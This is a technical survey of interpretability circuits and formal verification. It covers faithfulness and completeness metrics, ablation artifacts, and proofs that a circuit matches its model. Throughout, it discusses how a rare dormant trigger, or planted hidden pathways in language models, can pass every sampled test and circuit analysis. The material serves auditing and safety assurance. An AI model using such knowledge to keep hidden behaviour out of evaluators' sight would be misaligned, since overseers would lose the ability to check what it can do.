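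Coverage is harder to establish when the explanation concerns a hidden layer, because the bound must hold for every activation that inputs in the domain can produce. Ladner and Althoff call a sparse autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if $\|H - \mathrm{SAE}(H)\|_\infty \le \delta$ for every $H$ in the set, so no coordinate is off by more than $\delta$. They draw each set as a box around activations recorded from paraphrases of one sentence. The boxes don't yet fit together from one block to the next, so nobody has proved that they contain every activation the original set of inputs can produce.

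Bigger boxes lead to much larger proved bounds. For a standard sparse autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff's median proved bound was 11 when each activation could vary by 0.01, and 320 when it could vary by 0.1.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose a research programme to bound the detail that an explanation discards. They draw on renormalisation, which physicists use to show when small-scale detail stops mattering at larger scales. They want interpretability tools to come with guarantees, "or at least diagnostics", for when it is safe to ignore such detail. Ignoring whatever has low variance would not be enough, because that would include the rare trigger, which has almost no variance.

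Errors in one layer also pass through all the layers after it. Suppose the explanation replaces layer $k$ with an approximation that is off by at most $\delta_k$, and that the real layer can stretch the distance between two activations by a factor of at most $L_k$. Then the total error $e_k$ after that layer satisfies

$$e_k \le L_k\, e_{k-1} + \delta_k.$$

The first term is the old error after stretching, and the second is the new error. The bound requires $\delta_k$ to hold on the activations the explanation produces, which may differ from the model's own. With 12 layers and an error of 0.01 in each, the total error is at most 0.12 if no layer stretches distances. If every layer can double them, the bound is $0.01 \times (2^{12} - 1)$, or about 41.

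The real error may be far smaller than the worst case, because errors often partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, met this problem in a one-layer transformer. They approximated several of its weight matrices separately, with a small error in each. When they allowed for the worst way these errors could combine, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up.

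The two trigger models show why the bound has to depend on the weights. The explanation "it outputs the difference" is the same for both, and so are nearly all test results, but only one model can be certified. Gross and colleagues' proofs combine a program that computes a number from the weights with a theorem that this number is a lower bound on the model's accuracy, whatever the weights are. People use their understanding of the model to choose the program, so a mistaken understanding can make the bound useless but not false. Gross and colleagues account separately for the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic.

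Gross and colleagues also give an idea of how much less computation a proof can need when it draws on an understanding of the model. Their models pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Trying all of them takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. A proof based on a partial understanding of the model takes about $2^{25}$, roughly four million times fewer. It guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, compared with a true accuracy of 99.9%. That guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, so it doesn't show that any particular mistake is absent.

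Xiang and Shao's savings were less clear. Checking the 27 small networks took 13 seconds, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the nine uncertain networks accounted for 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds, and they still needed a full check. The 13 seconds also appear to exclude the time spent finding $\delta$, which involved analysing the original network as part of the joined one.

How tight $\delta$ is also depends on how the verifier computes it. In the trigger example, interval arithmetic puts the model in $[0, 2]$ and the explanation in $[0, 1]$, and subtracting these ranges puts the difference in $[-1, 2]$. If the verifier subtracts the explanation from the model before computing ranges, $|x_1 - x_2|$ cancels and the difference is in $[0, 1]$. *NeuroDiff* (2020), a tool for comparing two networks, similarly tracks the differences between corresponding neurons as well as their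 individual ranges. An explanation that follows the model's structure might make this kind of cancellation easier, which would be a practical reason to care about explanatory faithfulness after all.

### Describing a model from the inside

Interpretability researchers start with nothing and add the mechanisms they find, while a verifier starts with everything that might happen and removes what it can prove impossible. Circuits, features and causal abstractions therefore resemble underapproximations in how they are built, but this doesn't make them underapproximations of the model's behaviour, because a subset of a model's components is not a subset of its behaviours.

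*Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) defines both kinds of approximation by the states a program can reach, but for a model we can use input-output pairs instead. A list of recorded runs is then an underapproximation, because the model produced each output from its input.

An explanation that predicts one output for each input is neither an underapproximation nor an overapproximation unless it is exactly right. A deterministic network has exactly one output per input, so each wrong prediction adds an input-output pair that the model lacks and omits the pair that it has. Adding a proved $\delta$ turns the explanation into an overapproximation, and restricting it to inputs on which it is exact would turn it into an underapproximation.

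A proof that a bug exists may leave out whole paths through a program. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, add that it must keep the details of the paths it follows, while a proof of correctness may drop details. Explanations built from circuits or features usually leave out some paths and some details.

Running an ablated model, in which some components have fixed values, does not avoid the problem. The network from the previous section computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ as the sum of two neurons, $h_1 = \rho(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \rho(x_2 - x_1)$, and its output never exceeds 1. The average value of $h_1$ over uniform inputs is $1/6$. If a researcher fixes $h_1$ at that average and runs the network on $(0, 1)$, the output is $1/6 + 1$, or about 1.17.

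Patching goes further. If the researcher takes $h_1 = 1$ from a run on $(1, 0)$ and pastes it into a run on $(0, 1)$, where $h_2 = 1$, the output is 2. The interval method gave the same loose upper bound for this network because it also combined values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that no single input produces.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that repeatedly swapping individual coordinates between a model's natural activations will eventually produce an activation outside the natural set, unless that set happens to be a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

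These unnatural activations can switch on what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a neuron computes $\rho(a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4)$ and is zero for every natural activation in two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ raises the neuron to 0.5. The network then outputs "A", as the experimenter expected, but only because of a neuron that is inactive on natural examples of A. Gao and colleagues, who test their circuits with mean ablation, acknowledge the objection that this method can push a model into unnatural states, but argue that it reduces faithfulness only slightly.

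Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest value it reached on any benchmark prompt, so every unit stayed at zero on all of them. This reproduces the rare trigger in real language models. Tests on those prompts can't distinguish the altered model from the original, but interventions often activate the pathways.

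How often this happens in unaltered models is less clear. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons outside their natural range. The figure was about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but they had deliberately barred the method in that test from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures could be too low, because the same detection method scored only between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, where 0.5 is chance, when every neuron in a planted pathway stayed within its usual range. So if an ablated or patched model does something unsafe, researchers still need to find an input that makes the original model do it before they can call it a counterexample.

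## Circuits and the scores that say how complete they are

A circuit describes only part of a model, so researchers usually test it by disabling everything else and checking whether the circuit can still do its task. In the most studied case, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) looked for the parts of the language model GPT-2 small that identify indirect objects.

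### Finding the circuit

The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured GPT-2's logit difference, which here is the raw score it gives "Mary" minus the raw score it gives "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

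They then worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. Next they looked for the heads that feed into the ones that mattered, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

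To run this circuit alone, Wang and colleagues had to replace the outputs of all the other heads. The simplest replacement is zero, but later parts of the model may rely on a head's usual output, and zeros gave them noisy results. They instead used each head's average output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. Averaging removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as who is named, and keeps what stays the same, such as the grammar. Other researchers resample, replacing a head's output with its output on one other sentence.

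### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write $M$ for the whole model, $C$ for the circuit, and $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ is ablated. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|,$$

which should be small. For their circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

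The 87% comes from the circuit's 26 heads plus a large amount of computation that the circuit doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left running all the MLPs, the layers that process each position in the text separately. When they ablated every MLP after the first in the full model, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that GPT-2 now scored the wrong name above the right one.

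A faithful circuit can also miss parts that do the same job. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and either is enough for the task. Then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, even though the model uses both. The completeness test catches this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model. It requires that

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

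If $C = C_1$ and $K = C_1$, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still does the task using $C_2$.

GPT-2 has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit.

The last criterion, minimality, checks that the circuit has no useless heads. For every head $v$ in $C$ there should be some set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

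$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head in the circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is not a demanding standard.

The circuit failed Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so they tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. A gap of 100% would equal the difference between the intact model and one with no preference between the names. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

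"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and two "negative" heads, which make the right name less likely. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, a better score than the fuller circuit's. The completeness test successfully showed that this circuit was incomplete, using only random subsets. When the one-head-at-a-time search chose the subsets, both circuits did about equally badly.

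Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests. For example, a circuit equivalent to the model should outscore it on about half the inputs. The indirect-object circuit failed all three of their strict tests, and removing about 20% of its connections had little effect on its faithfulness. Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers did pass all three. The indirect-object circuit is still far from arbitrary, since it was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model.

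### Causal scrubbing

These scores test which components matter, but not whether researchers are right about what each one computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that tests both. The researcher draws the supposed algorithm as a graph and matches each node to a part of the model.

Suppose the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number of the input is above 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D outputs whether either check succeeded. Then A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers are above 3. The method works back from the output towards the input, replacing each activation with one from a random input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right,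 the model's average performance should hardly change.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the model's performance, while two less specific versions recovered 84% and 88%. They also tested an account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. A simple account recovered 35% of a two-layer language model's performance, and a revised one recovered 86%. This is a good use of the method, because they learned from the low score that the popular explanation was missing something.

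A high score is less informative because, as Redwood Research acknowledge, the method can pass a hypothesis that is false or importantly incomplete. For instance, if a hypothesis ignores heads that make the right answer less likely, like the negative heads in GPT-2, the scrubbed model does better than it should, which can hide the drop in performance from other missing parts. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the test data. Redwood Research suggest letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to change the score as much as possible.

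Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later wrote that its negative results led the team to give up interpretability research within a few months. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model.

### How the score moves with the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had ablated models in the same way. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit using different ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had described this circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions in the sentence, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly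 than GPT-2 does. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values rather than averages, and when they ablated every position rather than specific ones.

The score also depends on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a substantially higher score, partly because a few sentences score in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such extreme values come from the metric rather than the circuit, since the percentage becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. That seems right, but it doesn't explain all the variation, because the scores for the middle half of the sentences still spanned up to 50 percentage points.

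The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that reports what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that information with zeros destroys it, so a circuit tested this way needs the connection, but resampling puts the same information back, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

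When researchers test a circuit by replacing activations outside it with averages or resampled values, the parts outside still contribute whatever they have in common across the test sentences, such as the tendency to output a name at all. The explanation doesn't cover that contribution, which may change on other inputs. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prove that a model lacks a behaviour.

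Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe another effect of ablation, which they call context distortion. The parts inside the circuit keep computing, but on inputs that the ablation has changed. A circuit might score well because it works with the replacement values rather than because it matches what the model normally does. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the faithfulness score favoured the circuit that gave the model's own answer less often on new prompts. For hand-edited circuits on a task about comparing years, the score favoured the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs when ablated values were replaced with zeros. When they restored some of the model's original signals in 100 selected cases, the score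 switched to favouring the other circuit in 96.

But their measure of which circuit is better also involves running each circuit with resampled activations. So the result shows that two reasonable scores often conflict, but not which is closer to the model's real mechanism.

### Standard benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to standardise the scoring. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

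$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the network. To avoid judging a method by a single circuit, they build circuits $C_k$ of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimate two areas:

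$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR rewards a circuit for doing the task well, even when it outperforms the network. CMD penalises a circuit for doing better or worse than the network, so it is closer to what a certificate would require. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used both measures.

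Circuits found by a common discovery method can do poorly even on the type of prompt used to find them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits found by edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. On the type of prompt used to find them, 17 of the 59 circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3, and four of those scored zero or less, no better than the fully ablated model.

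### Many circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a perfect score picks out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its answers perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

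The number of circuits fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once, so a large model may have fewer circuits per task than these toy networks suggest. But the problem also occurs in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The discovery method was probably selecting among many circuits that do the same thing. The paper also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a chosen component, as many studies do, can raise a circuit's measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

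The transfer rule needs only one explanation with a proved bound on its error, so having many equally good circuits doesn't in itself prevent a certificate. The problem is that explanations can agree on every test input and differ elsewhere. For example, $|x_1 - x_2|$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ both compute XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1, but at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ the first gives 0 and the second gives ½.

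### What a perfect score would leave open

The model with the rare trigger has three neurons. Two of them, $h_1$ and $h_2$, add up to $|x_1 - x_2|$, and the third is the trigger. Suppose a researcher proposes the circuit $C = \{h_1, h_2\}$, ablates neurons by setting them to zero, and lets $F$ be the average output over 1,000 random inputs. There is a 99.95% chance that none of those inputs activates the trigger.

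The circuit then agrees with the model on every test input even though it leaves out the trigger, so its faithfulness is perfect. Its completeness is also perfect, which the researcher can check here for every subset $K$. If $K$ is empty, the circuit and the model both output $|x_1 - x_2|$. If $K$ contains one neuron, they output the value of the other, and if it contains both neurons, they output 0. The circuit is also minimal, because removing either neuron halves the average output, lowering it by about 1/6.

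More random testing can bound a circuit's error on most inputs, but no number of samples can bound the maximum error without further assumptions about the model. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* proves how many random samples are needed to bound a given percentile of the error. In one of its examples, 31,236 samples give an upper bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. The error on the remaining one input in a thousand could be any size, and the trigger affects only one input in two million.

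Real circuits have bad cases too. The same study compared the indirect-object circuit with GPT-2 on a million pairs of an input and a replacement prompt. The average divergence between their outputs was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of the worst sentences involved a "kiss" or a "necklace", and the study suggests that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit may be dormant except in romantic contexts. This is only a hypothesis, but an average over mostly unromantic sentences would hide such behaviour. Some failures probably come from the ablation itself, since seven of the ten worst cases for a circuit that completes Python documentation used the same replacement prompt. A circuit for comparing years did much better, giving the model's top answer even in its ten worst cases.

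A more basic problem is that running a circuit on its own removes parts of the model that might produce the behaviour. To run the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of about 99% of all combinations of head and position. If GPT-2 had heads that produce insults in some other context, they would probably be among those replaced, since choosing between "Mary" and "John" doesn't require them. The absence of insults from the circuit's output would then be no evidence that GPT-2 can't produce them.

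Researchers find circuits by looking for what a behaviour depends on, so they need examples of the behaviour first. They therefore can't use the feared behaviour itself as the task if it never appears in the tests. For example, suppose $m$ in Mueller and colleagues' formula counts how often the model insults the user. If neither the full model nor the fully ablated one does so in the tests, $f$ is 0/0, which is undefined.

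Defenders of circuits can reply that completeness tests are designed to detect what the circuit leaves out. These tests compare the circuit with a model in which the other parts are still running, and they have found real omissions, including GPT-2's backup heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that faithfulness doesn't measure how much the intact model depends on a circuit, and adds a score for how much performance is lost when the circuit is removed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts a circuit's connections by whether they combine like AND, OR or addition. Backups go unnoticed in the OR case because removing either input alone changes nothing.

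*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) checked directly for a backup circuit. After finding a circuit for whether a noun refers to something alive, it deleted the circuit's connections and ran the same search on what remained. In four models, the search found almost nothing. According to the paper, a backup might still exist if it is spread over many connections, or if finding it requires different data or a different objective.

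A circuit that passes these checks is less likely to have missed something that regularly contributes to the task. But the checks all measure task performance on the test prompts. They all miss the trigger neuron because it does nothing on those prompts, whichever other neurons the researcher removes. In a deeper network, removing heads changes the inputs to later parts and could accidentally activate a dormant one. That might explain some of the large gaps Wang and colleagues found, though the cause could equally be an unnatural state that no sentence produces. A completeness test would expose the trigger neuron only if the researcher included an input that activates it, and that input would already be a counterexample. Ruling out such inputs requires a proof that also covers the parts outside the circuit, which is why Hadad and colleagues compare circuits with their networks using a verifier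 instead of samples.

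## Circuits proved to match the model

To compare a circuit with its model, Hadad and colleagues make a copy of the model in which every component outside the circuit has a fixed value, usually zero. They join the original and the copy into a single network, much as Xiang and Shao did with pairs of aircraft networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$ when both receive the same input.

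### Two kinds of robust circuit

Write $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ for the circuit's output on an input $z$ when the components outside it have the fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust on a domain $Z$ if

$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

This is the first condition of the transfer rule, with the circuit as the explanation. An input-robust circuit is therefore a conservative explanation on $Z$, provided the norm is taken over all the outputs used to define the unsafe set.

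In the model with the rare trigger, the circuit $\{h_1, h_2\}$ got perfect scores on random samples. If $Z$ is the box of inputs within 0.05 of $(0.9, 0.9)$, the inputs sum to at most 1.9, so the trigger stays off and the circuit matches the model exactly. If $Z$ is the whole square, the smallest possible $\delta$ is 1, and a verifier trying to prove a smaller $\delta$ could find the corner where the trigger fires.

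The second definition concerns the replacement values. The circuit runs on a fixed input $x$, while the components outside it take the activations they would have on another input $z$. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within $\delta$ of $f(x)$ for every $z$ in $Z$. To check this, Hadad and colleagues run the full network on $z$ and feed its activations into the circuit.

The network $y = h_1 + h_2$ outputs 1 on the input $(1, 0)$. If $z$ must be within 0.1 of that input, $h_2$ is always zero and the circuit $\{h_1\}$ also outputs exactly 1. If $z$ can be anywhere in the square, $h_2$ can be 1, and the circuit then outputs 2.

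A small neighbourhood makes this test easy to pass, because the pasted activations are almost the same as those the network would have had without patching. In one run of an experiment that required both kinds of robustness, the search removed every component and the empty circuit still passed. Patching robustness also covers only the listed inputs $x$, so a claim that a behaviour is absent across a continuous domain needs input robustness.

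### How small a circuit can be

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that still matches the model, but "smallest" has several meanings. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, using a network that takes two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs the XOR of six components. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ each copy $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and $v_6$ is always 0. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ for all four input combinations.

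| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one component whose removal breaks it | $\{v_1, v_6\}$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

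The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is not subset-minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is enough. (Hadad and colleagues' own example of the weakest grade is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$, but removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

The stronger grades of minimality generally take more checks. Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the network's size, while finding a locally minimal one can take a number that grows quadratically. A single pass that tries removing each component once gives a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

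Monotonicity can fail in very simple networks. Suppose $x$ is between 0 and 1 and the output is $\rho(x) - \rho(x) + x$, with a separate component for each term. The third component alone gives the exact output, but adding the first one doubles it. Removing any single component from the full network makes the output wrong, so the search stops at the full network and never finds the one-component circuit.

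Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness, the patching domain contains the input domain, and activations that parts of the network can have separately can also occur together. The last condition is demanding. It fails, for example, in a network $y = h_1 + h_2$ where either neuron can be 1 but never both at once. The condition resembles the box condition that Grant and colleagues found for patched activations to stay natural.

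The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks it. If faithfulness is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest collection of components that does this is the smallest faithful circuit. On a small digit classifier, searching for blocking sets of up to three components took thousands of verifier calls per image. Even an incomplete list of blocking sets gives a lower bound on circuit size, and some circuits from the simpler search matched that bound, so they were as small as possible.

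These grades don't affect a certificate's validity. $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both match the network exactly, so either can serve as the explanation in the transfer rule. A smaller circuit is just easier to read and check.

### Proofs against samples

Hadad and colleagues tested their method on three image classifiers and TaxiNet, a network that helps steer taxiing aircraft. For each circuit, they took three images, started with the whole network, and tried removing components one at a time, working back from the output. The sampling version removed a component if the output on the three images stayed within $\delta$. The proving version removed a component only if α,β-CROWN proved that bound for every input in the boxes around those images. They then used α,β-CROWN to check the sampling version's circuits on the same boxes.

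| Network | Components | Radius | $\delta$ | Sampled circuit: mean size | Sampled circuits that passed | Proved circuit: mean size | Mean time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
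| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Every proved circuit passed because of how the search works. The sampled circuits each took less than a third of a second to find, but most failed within a tiny distance of the images used to find them. The shares exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the check of the sampled circuit timed out. The proved circuits needed only about one to three extra components on average, so circuits that match the model on a small box can still be fairly small.

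Proved circuits get larger as the box grows. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average proved circuit from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 of the network's 34, and no sampled circuit passed. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. A claim that a model lacks a behaviour usually has to cover a much larger domain than these boxes. If the trend continues, the only circuit with a proof will often be almost the entire network.

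The patching experiments gave similar results. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed the patching test, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10, the proving version took about 90 minutes per circuit and kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues excluded 31% of those cases from the comparison because they timed out.

### What the proofs rule out

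Most of these proofs cover only one of the network's outputs. For the classifiers, Hadad and colleagues bounded the error in the score of the correct class. Suppose a traffic-sign circuit gives "stop" a score of 9 and no other sign more than 3. If the error bound is $\delta = 5$, the full network must give "stop" at least 4. But the proof doesn't limit the other scores, so the network could still give a different sign the highest score.

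On MNIST, they also tried bounding the error in every score by $\delta = 4$. The proved circuits averaged 28.1 of the 34 neurons, and only 6% of the sampled circuits passed. Even with this bound, we can be sure the network agrees with the circuit's top-scoring digit only if that digit leads every other by more than 8, because its score could be 4 lower in the network and another digit's 4 higher.

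A more basic problem is that the circuit doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification. The joined network contains the entire original network as well as the circuit, and the search needs a new query for each component it tries to remove. Someone who only wants to know whether the classifier can mislabel an image in one of these boxes could run α,β-CROWN on the classifier directly.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on verifiers that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and they expect it to reach further as verifiers improve. They are probably right, but better verifiers would also make it easier to check the model directly. The circuit could save time for someone ruling out many behaviours on the same domain. The bound $\delta$ doesn't depend on the unsafe set, so they could prove it once and then check each behaviour on the circuit alone, as Xiang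 and Shao did with their smaller aircraft networks.

### Certified against changes in the data

The certificate in *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) covers whether the choice of components is stable when a few examples in the dataset change, not how well the circuit matches the model. Such changes can alter which circuit a discovery method finds. The paper runs an existing method on 1,000 random subsamples of the dataset, each made by deleting examples independently with probability 0.6. A component is certified as part of the circuit if more than 95% of the runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95% leave it out. The procedure abstains on the remaining components, which are also left out of the circuit.

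Suppose someone now changes one example. A random subsample has a 60% chance of deleting that example, in which case the change makes no difference. The probability that a run includes a given component can therefore move by at most 0.4, and a component with a probability above 0.95 stays above 0.55, which is still a majority. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the majority survives $r$ edits if

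$$\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac12.$$

The default settings for images give $r = 1$. Anani and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the 1,000 runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

This guarantee is useful against the concern that a circuit is an artifact of the dataset. The method also works on much larger models than Hadad and colleagues' method does. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the connections to reach 100% accuracy, while the ordinary method's circuit needed 30%.

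But a certified circuit can still behave differently from the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, the certified circuits from one image classifier averaged 94% accuracy, while the full classifier got 7%. The circuits must therefore disagree with the classifier on at least 87% of the images, averaged over classes. Each circuit is for a single class and was tested only on images of that class, so removing the parts that recognise other classes makes the task easier.

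The rare trigger shows that the certificate does little to establish that a behaviour is absent. If the trigger neuron is inactive on every example, a discovery method that keeps the most active neurons will leave it out of every run, and the procedure will certify it as outside the circuit. Adding an input that activates the trigger would not change the majority result, because about 60% of the runs would delete that input. Anani and colleagues warn that people could mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model.

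### A circuit that had to be built

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to prove more about circuits in language models. The tasks are to close a string with the matching quotation mark, single or double, and a bracket with the matching bracket, square or curly. Somani checks four properties. The circuit must agree with a short reference program on every input in the domain, and must give the same answer when only irrelevant parts of the input change. Removing any of its edges must change the answer on at least one input. The answer must also survive any small change to the last layer's activations.

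The first experiment used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and only 128 possible inputs for each task. Circuits with three edges for quotes and six for brackets passed all four checks. Somani points out that with so few inputs, trying them all is enough to establish agreement with the program. The last property, however, needs a proof because it covers a continuous range of activations.

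That proof is short if the model has no normalisation before its output. Let $r$ be the final activations and let token $t$ have the score $u_t \cdot r + b_t$. If the right token $y$ leads $t$ by a margin $m$, changing every coordinate of $r$ by up to $\varepsilon$ can reduce the lead by at most $\varepsilon \|u_y - u_t\|_1$. The answer is therefore safe exactly when

$$m > \varepsilon \|u_y - u_t\|_1 \quad \text{for every other candidate } t.$$

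Somani then adapted a model the size of GPT-2 small to make it easier to verify. The model used piecewise-linear substitutes for the softmax and the usual activation function, and further training made it possible to remove all the normalisation layers. These changes raised its loss on web text slightly, from 3.13 to 3.21.

Finding exact circuits in this model was much harder. Somani selected circuits on one set of prompts and tested each once on new prompts. The first bracket circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts and the second on 255 of 256. The third got all 512 right but kept all 144 attention heads. The last quote circuit, with 17 edges, missed one prompt out of 512. Both tasks amount to finding the opening mark and copying its type, so the difference probably comes from how this model spreads the work across its components.

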